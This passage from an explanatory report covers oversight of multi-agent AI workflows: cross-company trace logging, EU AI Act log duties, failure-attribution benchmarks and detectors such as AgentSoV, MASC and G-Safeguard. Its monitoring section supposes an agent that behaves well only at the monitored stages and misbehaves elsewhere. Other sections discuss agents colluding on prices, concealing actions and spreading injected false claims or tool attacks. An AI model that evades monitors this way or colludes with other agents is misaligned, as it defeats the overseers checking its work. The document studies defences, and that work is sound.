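Company A is in much the same position as an orchestrator that receives only its sub-agents' final messages. But when one company runs the whole workflow, an engineer can open the sub-agent's log if a reply looks wrong. Company A's engineer has to ask company B for the log, and company B may refuse or may have deleted it.

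The task identifier makes it easier to match the two companies' logs if both are available. It is less useful when company B passes part of the job to company C, because that part becomes a new task with its own identifier, and company A may never learn that it exists. A trace identifier could follow the job through all three companies, because A2A runs over ordinary web connections and its requests can carry the identifier. But B may decide not to forward it, and W3C's standard lets a service at the edge of a secure network replace incoming identifiers to protect the network against abuse.

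A common identifier mainly helps companies find matching records quickly if a contract, an investigator or a court later requires them to. It doesn't oblige anyone to share those records. Some business partners will have good reasons to refuse to share more than the identifier, because their agents' prompts and plans may be trade secrets or contain other customers' data.

### What logging costs

The text that agents read and write takes up far more space than the bare structure of a trace. In OpenTelemetry's conventions, the field for a model's input contains the chat history, and an agent sends the whole history again with each call. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, and each adds 8 kilobytes of text, about 2,000 tokens. Storing every addition once takes 0.8 megabytes. Storing the full input at every call takes

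$$8 \times \frac{100 \times 101}{2} = 40{,}400 \text{ kilobytes}$$

or about 40 megabytes. At 10,000 such runs a day, six months of logs would come to about 1.5 terabytes by the first method and 74 by the second. It is therefore worth storing repeated text only once. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that keeping and processing every model call, reasoning step and message would become impractical.

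Srikumar and Nguyen recommend logging in more detail where an agent could do more harm. They point to network security, where companies learned to record perhaps one data packet in a thousand. Sampling this sparse would usually miss rare misconduct. Another option is to keep all records briefly, then save only those from tasks that failed or took unusually long. This would discard the evidence when a wrong answer looked like a success, as in the capitals example.

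Joining the logs also increases the risk to privacy. Prompts and tool results may contain medical details, passwords or private emails, and OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to include personal data. Someone who obtains the joined trace gets in one place data that was previously spread over several companies. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format to specify from the start what companies log, who can read it and how long they keep it.

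One compromise is to keep the text in a separate store with restricted access and put a reference to it in the trace. The trace can also include a hash, a short code calculated from the text. Anyone who later gets permission to read the text can recalculate the hash to check whether the text has been altered. An overseer without that permission can still follow the order of the calls, but can't tell whether the searcher returned the right cities.

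Even a complete trace can be displayed in a way that hides what the agents did. Nguyen and colleagues warn that trace viewers often collapse a series of tool calls into one line such as "Analyze data", and that expanding one agent's entry may not show what another agent did as a result. As with their approval-screen example, they did not measure how often this happens.

### What the EU AI Act requires

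The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used for hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness and performing safety functions in certain regulated products. A workflow that looks up capitals would not count. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work.

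| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and let the deployer monitor its operation |
| 14 | The provider, partly through measures that the deployer carries out | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it safely |
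| 26 | The deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Monitor the system, suspend its use and inform the provider and authorities if it may pose a serious risk, and keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months |

Article 19 likewise requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, can change the retention period in both cases.

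Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act therefore did not yet require companies to keep these logs as of early October 2026.

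The Act was written with single systems in mind, and it is unclear how it applies when several providers' agents share a task. Suppose a bank's orchestrator decides on loans using a credit-history agent from one company and an identity-checking agent from another. If the three together form one high-risk system, whoever assembled them is probably its provider and must make sure it logs the relevant events. But that company can't record what happens inside the other companies' agents. If they are three separate systems, the identity-checking agent might not be high-risk at all, and its provider would then have no duty under Article 12.

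The duty to keep logs covers only logs under a company's control. Each of the three companies could meet it by storing its own records, and Articles 12, 14 and 26 don't require a common trace identifier or a joined record. Article 12 also largely doesn't specify what the logs must contain. It sets out a minimum list for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, but doesn't mention prompts, reasoning or messages between agents.

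Article 25 offers a partial solution. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The bank could use such a contract to demand a shared identifier and access to the other agents' logs. It is less clear how this would work if the orchestrator picked an unfamiliar agent from its agent card mid-task, with no contract in place.

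Stopping the work is similarly difficult. An employee at the bank can halt the bank's orchestrator, which can send cancellation requests to the other agents. But she can't force another company's agent to comply, and if that agent has already passed the work on to a fourth company, she may not know whom to contact.

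## Choosing which points to monitor

Even a complete joined trace has to be read, which takes time or compute. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent 84 hours looking for the causes of 184 failed runs. That is almost half an hour per failure, partly because they had to open the web pages an agent had visited to see whether it had overlooked something. A language model is faster, but having GPT-4o judge a Magentic-One run one step at a time used about 88,000 tokens, five times as many as giving it the whole log at once.

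Much of this reading is also repetitive. In the capitals example, "Jakarta and Bangkok" appears in the searcher's reply, the instruction to the coder, the coder's answer and the final response. The coder's answer adds little information for a monitor that already has the final response. The searcher's reply is more useful because it shows whether the pair was wrong before the coder started. Someone who can read only a few points should therefore choose points that provide different information.

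### Tracing a failure to one step

Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step caused a failure. Researchers can use it to compare monitoring points by hiding some of the agents' outputs and measuring how much harder it becomes to find the cause.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues define the cause by what would have happened without the mistake. Let $Z$ be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run $\tau$, correct the action at step $t$, and let the later steps follow from the correction. If $\tau^{(t)}$ is the new run, step $t$ is a decisive error when

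$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0$$

If several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. In the capitals example, that is the searcher's reply. The coder could also have prevented the failure by checking the distances, but its step came later.

The 184 failures make up a benchmark called Who&When. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One and 126 from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for each question. The experts used the logs to judge which step was decisive. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases, and they settled these by discussion.

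Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find which agent made the mistake in a log, and at which step. They gave it the whole log, showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly asked it which half of the log contained the mistake. Giving it the whole log worked best for identifying the agent, with 53.5% correct. Going step by step worked best for identifying the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods were almost always wrong.

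The pooled results were more useful than the diagnoses of single runs. Magentic-One's web searcher caused the most failures according to both the experts and all three methods. An overseer could therefore decide which agent to monitor by applying a method to many past runs, even if the method is too unreliable to diagnose a single run.

### How far the scores have risen

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compares published scores with those of rules that ignore the content of a run, such as always naming the last step as the point of failure.

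| How the step is chosen | Magentic-One runs | Algorithm-assembled teams |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4% | 19% |
| Best rule based on position alone | 12% (last step) | 16% (first step) |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, 2025 | 7–9% | 15–26% |
| Best published system | 28% | 52% |

The random figures come from Zhang, Yin and colleagues. The position rules average 14% over the two columns, the same as the best method of 2025, so that method showed no clear skill at finding the step. The best recent systems clearly have some skill.

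Several groups have trained specialised models to locate faults. *AgenTracer* presents an 8-billion-parameter model trained on runs whose faulty steps its developers knew because they had planted the faults or replayed the runs with corrections. *StepFinder* (2026) reports that a small sequence model outperformed language-model judges. *ASCon* (2026) reports 63.9% accuracy in identifying the faulty step and 81.6% in identifying the responsible agent on its main test, which uses different data, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy so far on both parts of Who&When, but also finds that identifying the step remains much harder than identifying the agent.

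General-purpose models have improved too. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Gate*, gave five open models the full logs and the correct answers to the tasks. The models found the right step in 21% to 41% of all 184 cases. An overseer of a live workflow would not have the correct answers.

A high score can also come from the way a benchmark defines the cause. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that handled customer requests for an airline and a shop. On three sets of failed runs, always naming the last step as the cause was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had failed by giving up, and the convention in such cases is to label the step where the agent stopped as the cause. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and found a step that made success impossible in only 66. In the other 530, the labelled step marks where the agent gave up, but there may have been no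 single wrong action for a monitor to catch.

Logs may leave out information that a reader needs. Chen, Wang and colleagues object in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that existing benchmarks record agents' outputs but not their inputs and context, which developers use to find faults. In the capitals example, someone with only the outputs could see that the pair of cities was wrong but not whether the search engine had returned a misleading page.

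### AgentSoV: a workflow as a production line

*AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues), the source of the capitals example, uses a method from manufacturing called Stream of Variation. A part that leaves one station slightly out of shape may cause a visible defect several stations later. Engineers model how such deviations travel along the line, then use the model to trace defects to their source and decide where to install sensors. In AgentSoV, the stations are stages of a workflow, and each "virtual sensor" is a set of numbers calculated from an agent's output.

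A stage groups steps that do one job, such as retrieval in the capitals example. Two equations describe stage $k$:

$$x_k = \underbrace{F_k x_{k-1}}_{\text{carried over}} + \underbrace{B_k u_k}_{\text{input}} + \underbrace{H_k z_k}_{\text{fault}} + \underbrace{w_k}_{\text{noise}}$$

$$y_k = C_k x_k + v_k$$

The first, the state equation, describes how the work develops. The second, the observation equation, describes what a monitor can see of it. The symbols mean:

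- $x_k$ is the state, a list of numbers for the condition of the work at this stage. A monitor cannot always see it directly.
- $u_k$ is the information the stage receives, such as an instruction.
- $z_k$ is a fault that enters at this stage. It is zero in a normal run.
- $y_k$ is the measurement taken from the stage's output.
- $w_k$ and $v_k$ are random variation in the work and in the measurement.

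The matrix $F_k$ determines how much of the previous stage's state carries over, $B_k$ how the input changes the state, $H_k$ how a fault enters the state, and $C_k$ which parts of the state appear in the output.

The measurements depend on the workflow. For agents that mainly call tools, Zhang, Xu and colleagues use measurements such as the number of failed calls. For Magentic-One, they convert each sub-agent's reply into 16 numbers that roughly represent its meaning. They add a term for the orchestrator's first fact sheet and plan, because a bad plan can directly affect every later stage.

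They estimate the normal behaviour from runs without faults. For a new run, the model predicts what each stage's output should look like, and the difference between the measurement and the prediction is the residual, $e_k$. A fault at stage $k$ changes the measurement at a later stage $\ell$ by $G_{\ell,k} z_k$, where

$$G_{\ell,k} = C_\ell \, \underbrace{F_\ell \cdots F_{k+1}}_{\text{later stages}} \, H_k$$

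This is the fault's propagated signature. Read from right to left, it shows how the fault enters the state, passes through each later stage and becomes visible in an output.

A large residual at one stage doesn't prove that the fault began there, because it may have come from an earlier stage. AgentSoV therefore looks for the faults that best explain the residuals of the whole run. If $e$ lists all the residuals and $G_k$ all the effects of a fault at stage $k$, it minimises

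$$\Big\| e - \sum_k G_k z_k \Big\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}} + \lambda \sum_k \| z_k \|$$

The first term measures what the proposed faults leave unexplained. The subscript $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to deviations that are common in normal runs. The second term penalises each proposed fault, so the method tends to select explanations with few faulty stages, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. When a test requires a single step, the answer is the stage with the largest estimated fault.

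### The capitals example in numbers

Let the state contain three numbers, for deviations in retrieval, reasoning and verification. Zhang, Xu and colleagues choose these values for illustration:

| Cause | Effect on retrieval | Effect on reasoning | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieval fault of size 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A reasoning fault of size 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A retrieval deviation of 1 at the previous stage | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
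| A reasoning deviation of 1 at the previous stage | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A verification deviation of 1 at the previous stage | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The first two rows are the columns of $H$, and the other three are the columns of $F_2$. Suppose the searcher returns the wrong pair, which we call a retrieval fault of size 1. If we leave out noise and normal inputs, the state after the first stage is $(1,\ 0.3,\ 0.2)$. Multiplying by $F_2$ gives the state one stage later, $(0.9,\ 0.45,\ 0.32)$. The middle value, for example, is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.45$.

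Now suppose the searcher was right and the coder made a reasoning error of size 0.45. The state at the second stage is then $(0,\ 0.45,\ 0)$. An observer who sees only the reasoning value sees 0.45 in both cases and cannot tell which agent was at fault. Reading the searcher's output distinguishes the two cases, because the retrieval value there is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Seeing all three values at the second stage would also work, but the coder's answer may not reveal them all.

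To choose stages under a budget, AgentSoV applies a standard rule from the design of experiments. Out of all sets $S$ of at most $b$ stages, it selects the one with the largest value of

$$\log\det\Big(\sum_{\ell \in S} \mathcal{I}_\ell + \eta I\Big)$$

The matrix $\mathcal{I}_\ell$ measures how strongly each possible fault shows in the output of stage $\ell$, compared with normal variation. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\eta$ is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. The determinant is large only if the chosen outputs respond to the faults in different proportions, so it stays close to zero if a second output responds in the same proportions as the first.

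The example can be extended to show how the rule works. Assume that the third stage behaves like the second and that all three outputs are equally noisy. Let a monitor get the retrieval value from the searcher's reply and the reasoning value from each of the other two outputs. A fault of size 1 then changes the readings as follows:

| Output | Retrieval fault by the searcher | Reasoning fault by the coder |
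|---|---|---|
| Searcher's reply | 1 | 0 |
| Coder's answer | 0.45 | 1 |
| Final response | 0.495 | 0.5 |

With a budget of two outputs, and ignoring $\eta$, the determinant is 1 for the searcher's reply and the coder's answer, 0.25 for the searcher's reply and the final response, and 0.07 for the coder's answer and the final response. The rule therefore selects the first pair.

If only one point can be monitored, the rule selects the coder's answer because both faults affect it, even though the answer can't show which fault occurred. This would be the wrong choice for an overseer who wants to stop a bad search result before the coder uses it. The rule measures how much the readings reveal about faults but ignores whether they arrive in time.

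### What the tests found

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested AgentSoV on three collections of runs. BFCL has 103 failures on tool-calling tasks. Each run has a single agent working over several turns, so the runs provide no evidence about communication between agents. The Magentic-One collection, which is different from the one in Who&When, has 54 labelled failures. AEGIS has 156 test runs in which researchers planted faults, sometimes in several agents at once.

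| Test | Random | Best GPT-5.5 method | AgentSoV without propagation | AgentSoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, right step | 11.7% | 16.5% | 27.6% | 37.5% |
| Magentic-One, right step | 13.6% | 31.5% | 35.9% | 39.3% |
| Magentic-One, right agent | 46.1% | 51.9% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| AEGIS, exact set of faulty agents | 9.0% | 16.5% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| AEGIS, first choice is a faulty agent | 44.9% | 86.8% | 88.6% | 89.7% |

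AgentSoV beat chance by a wide margin everywhere, but some of its competitors were weak. On BFCL, two of the three GPT-5.5 methods did worse than random guessing. On Magentic-One, GPT-5.5 with the whole log named the right agent 46.3% of the time, no better than chance. It was a stronger competitor at naming the step, where AgentSoV led by about eight percentage points, or four of the 54 failures.

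The results in the fourth column fit the theory poorly. For these, Zhang, Xu and colleagues set $F$ to zero, so that nothing carries over from one stage to the next. This lowered accuracy by ten percentage points on BFCL, but by less than four on every multi-agent test, and not at all on one of them. In these multi-agent workflows, most of the accuracy seems to come from comparing each output with what is normal for its input. Following faults from agent to agent, the reason for borrowing the method from manufacturing, added little.

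The scores may also be slightly too high. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested five values of $\lambda$ and chose the one with the highest step accuracy. If they did this on the same runs they then reported, the method had a small advantage that it would not have in a real deployment, where nobody knows the right step in advance.

The placement results depended heavily on the workflow. The selected 10% of stages was enough on Magentic-One, but on BFCL accuracy improved with broader coverage. The paper doesn't report how well a randomly selected 10% would have done on Magentic-One, so it is hard to know whether the selection rule worked well or the stages were so repetitive that almost any choice would have been enough.

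On AEGIS, hiding agent 4's outputs reduced accuracy most, but hiding agent 1's or agent 5's improved it. In the mathematics behind the selection rule, another reading never reduces the available information, so the improvement suggests that the model fits these two agents' outputs poorly. It would be prudent to test a proposed set of monitoring points on past failures with known causes before relying on the rule.

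Zhang, Xu and colleagues also used the model to estimate how much each instruction affects later stages, by removing one stage's input from the calculation and measuring the change in a later output. On Magentic-One, the input just before a failing stage had an average influence of about 0.40 on that stage, while an input four stages earlier had 0.13. A monitor placed only near the end of a long run may therefore detect little trace of an early instruction. But the failing stages did not always have the most influential inputs, so monitoring only influential instructions would miss some failures.

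Once fitted, the model took 0.024 seconds per BFCL run on one processor thread, compared with 2.7 seconds for the fastest GPT-5.5 method. An overseer could use it to screen every run and send only the suspicious ones to a language model or human reader.

### Where the model could mislead an overseer

AgentSoV is linear, so it assumes that a fault twice as large has twice the effect. Language-model agents may not behave this way. A coder might accept a distance that is slightly wrong but reject one that is absurd, so the larger error would do less harm. The 16 numbers that represent a reply may also be too coarse. "Jakarta and Bangkok" could get almost the same numbers as the correct pair, since both replies name two Asian capitals.

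The tests all used completed runs. The method finds the source of a fault by comparing the outputs that came after it, so the full diagnosis comes too late to prevent the damage. But choosing which stages to monitor requires only the fitted model, so an overseer could do this before a run begins and put live alarms at those stages. The model would need refitting if the agents, their instructions or their tools changed, since it might otherwise flag the new normal behaviour as a fault.

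The faults in these tests were mistakes or planted errors. None of the agents knew which outputs a monitor would read, and none tried to avoid detection. An agent that knew could behave well at the monitored 10% of stages and misbehave at the others. If the monitor instead read a random 10%, it would have a one-in-ten chance of reading any given harmful step, and about a 65% chance of reading at least one if the agent took ten. But a random choice would often skip the most informative stages, so it makes sense to read a few fixed points and add some random ones.

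### Watching the most connected agents

A much simpler rule is to monitor the agents with the most links. It needs only a diagram of the workflow, with no past runs and no fitted model. A more refined version uses betweenness, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others:

$$C_B(i) = \sum_{s \neq i \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{st}(i)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

Here $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest routes between agents $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(i)$ is the number of those that pass through agent $i$.

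An orchestrator with five sub-agents has a betweenness of 10, because all ten pairs of sub-agents are connected through it, and each sub-agent has a betweenness of 0. In a chain of six agents, the values are 0, 4, 6, 6, 4 and 0, so the rule selects agents near the middle. But monitoring the second, third and fourth agents would miss the messages between the last two, while monitoring the second, third and fifth would capture every message in the chain. If all six agents can write to one another, each has a betweenness of 0 and the same number of links, so neither version of the rule helps to choose between them.

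Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira, in *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems*, tested such rules against an attacker who tries to stay hidden. Their networks represent systems such as power grids and contain no language models. The defender chooses a set of monitored nodes, $M$. The attacker then chooses which nodes to attack, $A$, and does as much damage as possible without triggering an alarm. If $J(A, M)$ is that damage, the best choice for the defender is the one that achieves

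$$\min_M \max_A J(A, M)$$

Finding the best choice means considering every possible attack, which becomes slow as the network grows. Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira compared it with monitoring the most central node. They tested both on 30 random networks at each of six sizes, from 10 to 20 nodes, with one monitor and one or two attacked nodes. Betweenness did best of the three centrality measures they tried. When they monitored the node with the highest betweenness, the worst attack in the median network did less than 10% more damage than under the best choice for networks of up to 14 nodes, and less than 15% more for larger ones. The calculation took about 90% less time.

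In a standard model of a 14-node power grid, all three measures pointed to node 4, while the best node to monitor was node 2. Monitoring node 4 instead led to less than 2% more damage, compared with 10% more for node 8, so a central node was a good choice there, though not the best. The result may not carry over to language-model agents, because nodes in such models influence their neighbours according to known equations, whereas an agent can ignore or misread a message.

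Connectivity also doesn't measure what an agent contributes. In the Magentic-One tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the web searcher's outputs mattered most, although the searcher has far fewer links than the orchestrator. This shows that an overseer who monitors only the best-connected agent can miss important evidence. It doesn't show that the orchestrator's messages are worth less, since its instructions remained available as inputs to the model.

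Lin and colleagues combine the two considerations. Their utility score, $U_i$, is positive if agent $i$'s output makes the correct answer more likely according to a language model, and negative if it makes it less likely. A second score, $K_i$, is higher if the next agents adopt the output and if many others work from theirs. The risk score is

$$\max(0, -U_i)\,(1 + K_i)$$

Suppose a workflow runs from a searcher to a coder to the final response. The searcher and the coder each make the correct answer less likely by the same amount, with $U = -0.4$, and the next agent adopts 90% of what each wrote. Lin and colleagues' formula gives $K = 1.35$ for the searcher and $K = 0.9$ for the coder. Their risk scores are 0.94 and 0.76. The searcher ranks higher because its error can affect more of the later steps.

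Lin and colleagues tested five language models on Who&When. Adding a list of the eight riskiest steps to the full log improved four of the models by one to five percentage points and made the fifth slightly worse. The ranked list also worked better than randomly chosen steps. Calculating the risk score requires knowing the correct answer, which an overseer has only for practice tasks. If a workflow repeats the same kind of job, the overseer could first run it on practice tasks, see which agents most often rank as risky, and monitor those agents when the answer is unknown.

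## Detecting faults and misconduct across many agents

Ranking agents by risk helps an overseer decide whose records to open first, but some faults do not appear in any single record. Suppose an orchestrator gives the capitals question to two searchers. ASEAN has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025, but one searcher uses an old list of ten while the other uses the current list. Each returns the correct pair for its own list, so a monitor would find careful work in either record and would have to compare the two to see that the searchers disagree about which countries to include.

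### Faults that appear only in a comparison

| Fault | What one agent's record shows | What an overseer has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory beliefs | A consistent line of work | Different agents' answers to the same question |
| A task passed in circles | A normal request and a normal handover | The route of one task across all agents |
| A goal altered at each handover | An instruction, and work that fits it | Each instruction with the user's request |
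| Joint misconduct | An action with an innocent explanation | The actions of several agents over time |

To find contradictory beliefs, a monitor can extract each agent's claims and check them against one another. Twenty agents with ten claims each produce 19,900 pairs, so it helps to sort the claims by subject first. The answers agents give before they talk to each other are better evidence than later ones, because agents may stop disagreeing once they discuss their answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. A monitor that checked only the group's final answer would have missed the disagreement.

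A task can go in circles when each agent has a good reason to pass it on. For example, a coder may return a question about distances between capitals to a searcher because the coder lacks the coordinates, and the searcher may send it back because it cannot calculate distances. A monitor can detect such loops by following the task's identifier and counting how often the task returns to the same agent. But a draft also passes back and forth between a writer and a reviewer during normal revision, so the monitor has to check whether anything changed between visits.

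Goals can change through a series of small edits. Qi and colleagues cite a classification of handover faults with four types, which the capitals example can illustrate:

- Data gap: the searcher leaves out that its source covered only some countries.
- Referential drift: "the first pair" comes to mean a different pair.
- Signal corruption: the message contains a wrong city.
- Capability gap: the coder receives a job that it cannot do.

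A monitor that compares each instruction only with the previous one may miss gradual drift from the user's request. Suppose it converts instructions into vectors and measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. If each handover rotates the vector by 18 degrees in the same direction, each instruction's similarity to the previous one is about 0.95, but after five handovers its similarity to the user's request is 0. The monitor should therefore also compare every instruction with the original request. This will produce some false alarms, because a sensible subtask such as "find the coordinates of Dili" doesn't much resemble the request.

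Joint misconduct is the hardest of the four to establish. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, for example, the agents' prices may have matched because the agents were similar, not because they colluded. To tell the difference, an overseer would need a baseline, such as the prices set by agents that run on different models. Harm can also occur without misconduct. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that interactions can cause accidents even when every component works as designed, so checking the components cannot replace checking the whole system.

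### What the MAST taxonomy counts

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) gives some idea of how common different faults are. Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed it with six expert annotators in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It has 14 failure modes in three categories, which a language model used to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building multi-agent workflows.

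| Category | Share of failures | Share in an earlier version | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | 41.8% | An agent repeats steps (15.7% of all failures) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | 36.9% | The work drifts away from the task (7.4%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | 21.3% | Nobody checks the result properly |

The middle row doesn't give the share of faults that only a comparison of records can reveal, because it includes agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning, which a monitor can see in one record. It also leaves out repeated steps, which count as a design problem, although a task that circulates among three agents may look normal to each of them.

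The shares also depend on which workflows the researchers sampled. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* reports that the pattern of failures is associated with topology. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep private records, whereas MAST, according to the paper, comes from workflows in which the agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of the failures the paper lists, such as a useful capability that no other agent discovers, have no counterpart in MAST. Others are sharper versions of a MAST failure. For example, an agent that distorts the scope of a task resembles one that disobeys its specification.

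MAST's 14 failure modes can help an overseer decide which mistakes to look for, but none of them covers deliberate misconduct. The taxonomy therefore gives no estimate of how often agents cheat, conceal their actions or work together against their instructions.

### Judging each step as it arrives

One way to detect faults automatically is to score each message or step and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction*, present a detector of this kind called MASC. It learns what normal steps look like and doesn't need examples of errors. At each step, it works as follows:

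1. MASC converts the user's question and the role and output of every earlier agent into vectors.
2. A language model with fixed weights and a small trained layer use these vectors to predict the vector of the next step.
3. The agent produces its output, and MASC converts this into a vector too.
4. MASC calculates a score from the difference between the prediction and the output.

The score is

$$s(t) = \alpha\,\|\hat{x}_t - x_t\|^2 + \beta\,\big(1 - \cos(\hat{x}_t, p)\big)$$

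where $x_t$ is the actual step, $\hat{x}_t$ is the prediction, and $p$ is a prototype, a learned vector for a typical normal step. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much each part counts. Shen and colleagues added the prototype mainly for early steps, when there is little history to predict from. As the formula stands, however, it compares the prototype with the prediction and not with the agent's output. For a given history, the second part therefore adds the same amount whatever the agent writes.

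MASC uses the history because faulty steps look much like normal ones on their own. In one set of runs, the average faulty step and the average normal step were only 0.25 apart, while the distance among normal steps was 1.45. But the history may not help with the capitals question. After an instruction to find two capitals, the natural prediction is a pair of Asian cities, and "Jakarta and Bangkok" fits it well. MASC would be more likely to detect an off-topic reply from the searcher.

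Shen and colleagues tested MASC on Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues' collection of failed runs. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random faulty step a higher score than a random normal step. Random guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. Without access to the correct answers, MASC scored 78% on the Magentic-One runs and 76% on the other runs. GPT-4o-mini, judging one step at a time, scored 51% and 30%.

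MASC identified the exact faulty step in only 21% to 22% of these runs. This is compatible with the higher AUROC, because an AUROC of 78% means that in a 50-step run with one error, about 11 normal steps will, on average, score higher than the faulty one.

Who&When contains only failed runs, so these results do not measure how often MASC would raise an alarm during a successful one. A test on school mathematics problems offers indirect evidence. Shen and colleagues arranged agents in a chain, a fully connected group and a random design, and had another agent revise every step that a detector flagged. With MASC, average accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.6%. Two of the three weaker detectors lowered it to about 86.2%, probably in part because the revisions introduced errors into correct work.

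### Learning from the message graph

A different kind of detector looks at how agents' messages relate to one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, represent a workflow as a graph in which each agent is a node and each message route is a link. After every round of messages, their detector goes through these steps:

1. It converts each agent's outputs into a vector, and does the same for the messages on each link.
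2. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector using the vectors of the agents that write to it and the messages they sent.
3. It repeats the update several times, so that information from more distant agents can reach each node.
4. A classifier turns each agent's final vector into a probability that an attack has affected the agent.

The update for agent $i$ in layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{COMB}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\; \mathrm{AGGR}\{\psi(h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{ij}) : j \in N(i)\}\Big)$$

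Here $h_i$ is the agent's vector, $e_{ij}$ describes the messages on a link, and $N(i)$ is the set of agents that write to agent $i$. The function $\psi$ combines a neighbour's vector with its messages, AGGR pools the results, and COMB merges them with the agent's own vector. The classifier can therefore assign different probabilities to the same agent output, depending on what the agent's neighbours wrote.

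Unlike MASC, G-Safeguard needs examples of attacks to train on. Wang and colleagues made some agents in each group spread false claims or follow malicious instructions, and trained the detector on the labelled runs. When the detector flags an agent, the software cuts that agent's outgoing links.

The table shows the share of agents with incorrect or malicious output after three rounds. In the first test, attackers spread false answers to general-knowledge questions, and about 29% of the agents were already wrong before the rounds began. In the second test, the attack came through tools.

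| Design | False answers, GPT-4o-mini, no detector | With G-Safeguard | Tool attack, Claude 3.5 Haiku, no detector | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 45.9% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 29.2% |
| Tree | 45.3% | 31.9% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Star | 48.8% | 29.1% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Random | 54.2% | 29.4% | 17.5% | 24.2% |

G-Safeguard stopped almost all the spread of false answers in every topology. But the tool attack on Claude 3.5 Haiku did more damage with G-Safeguard than without it, also in every topology. The detector worked much better against tool attacks on GPT-4o-mini, the model used to produce its training data. An overseer should therefore test such a detector against the relevant model and attack, not just the topology.

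Wang and colleagues trained the detector on groups of eight agents, and it also worked on groups of 20 to 80. With 65 agents, it reduced the share of affected agents from 51% to 12%.

G-Safeguard reportedly recognised attackers with an accuracy above 80% in role-playing groups. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish missed attackers from false alarms. If accuracy is measured over all agents and one in eight is an attacker, a detector that never raises an alarm would be 87.5% accurate.

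### Newer graph detectors

G-Safeguard acts only after an agent has produced harmful output, which may be too late to prevent a leak. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to assess a message before the receiving agent processes it. It adds the message to a model of the workflow and uses a graph neural network to estimate how the message's effects would spread. A second network then tries to reconstruct the resulting vectors. Because this network was trained only on clean runs, its reconstruction should be poor when the message leads to an unfamiliar state. SAIGuard raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is too large for any agent or for the workflow as a whole.

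Shi and colleagues justify the check on the whole workflow with a small experiment. They attacked one of six agents through a tool and compared the vectors with those of a normal run. No agent deviated by more than 3%, but the combined state deviated by 52%.

Part of this gap may come from the measure itself. If the combined state is an average, it cannot move further than the agent that moves most. Its percentage change can be larger only if the average was already short because the agents' vectors largely cancelled out. A 52% deviation would then require an average less than 6% as long as the longest agent's vector. The result justifies checking the whole workflow, but it doesn't prove that the attack became 17 times more harmful.

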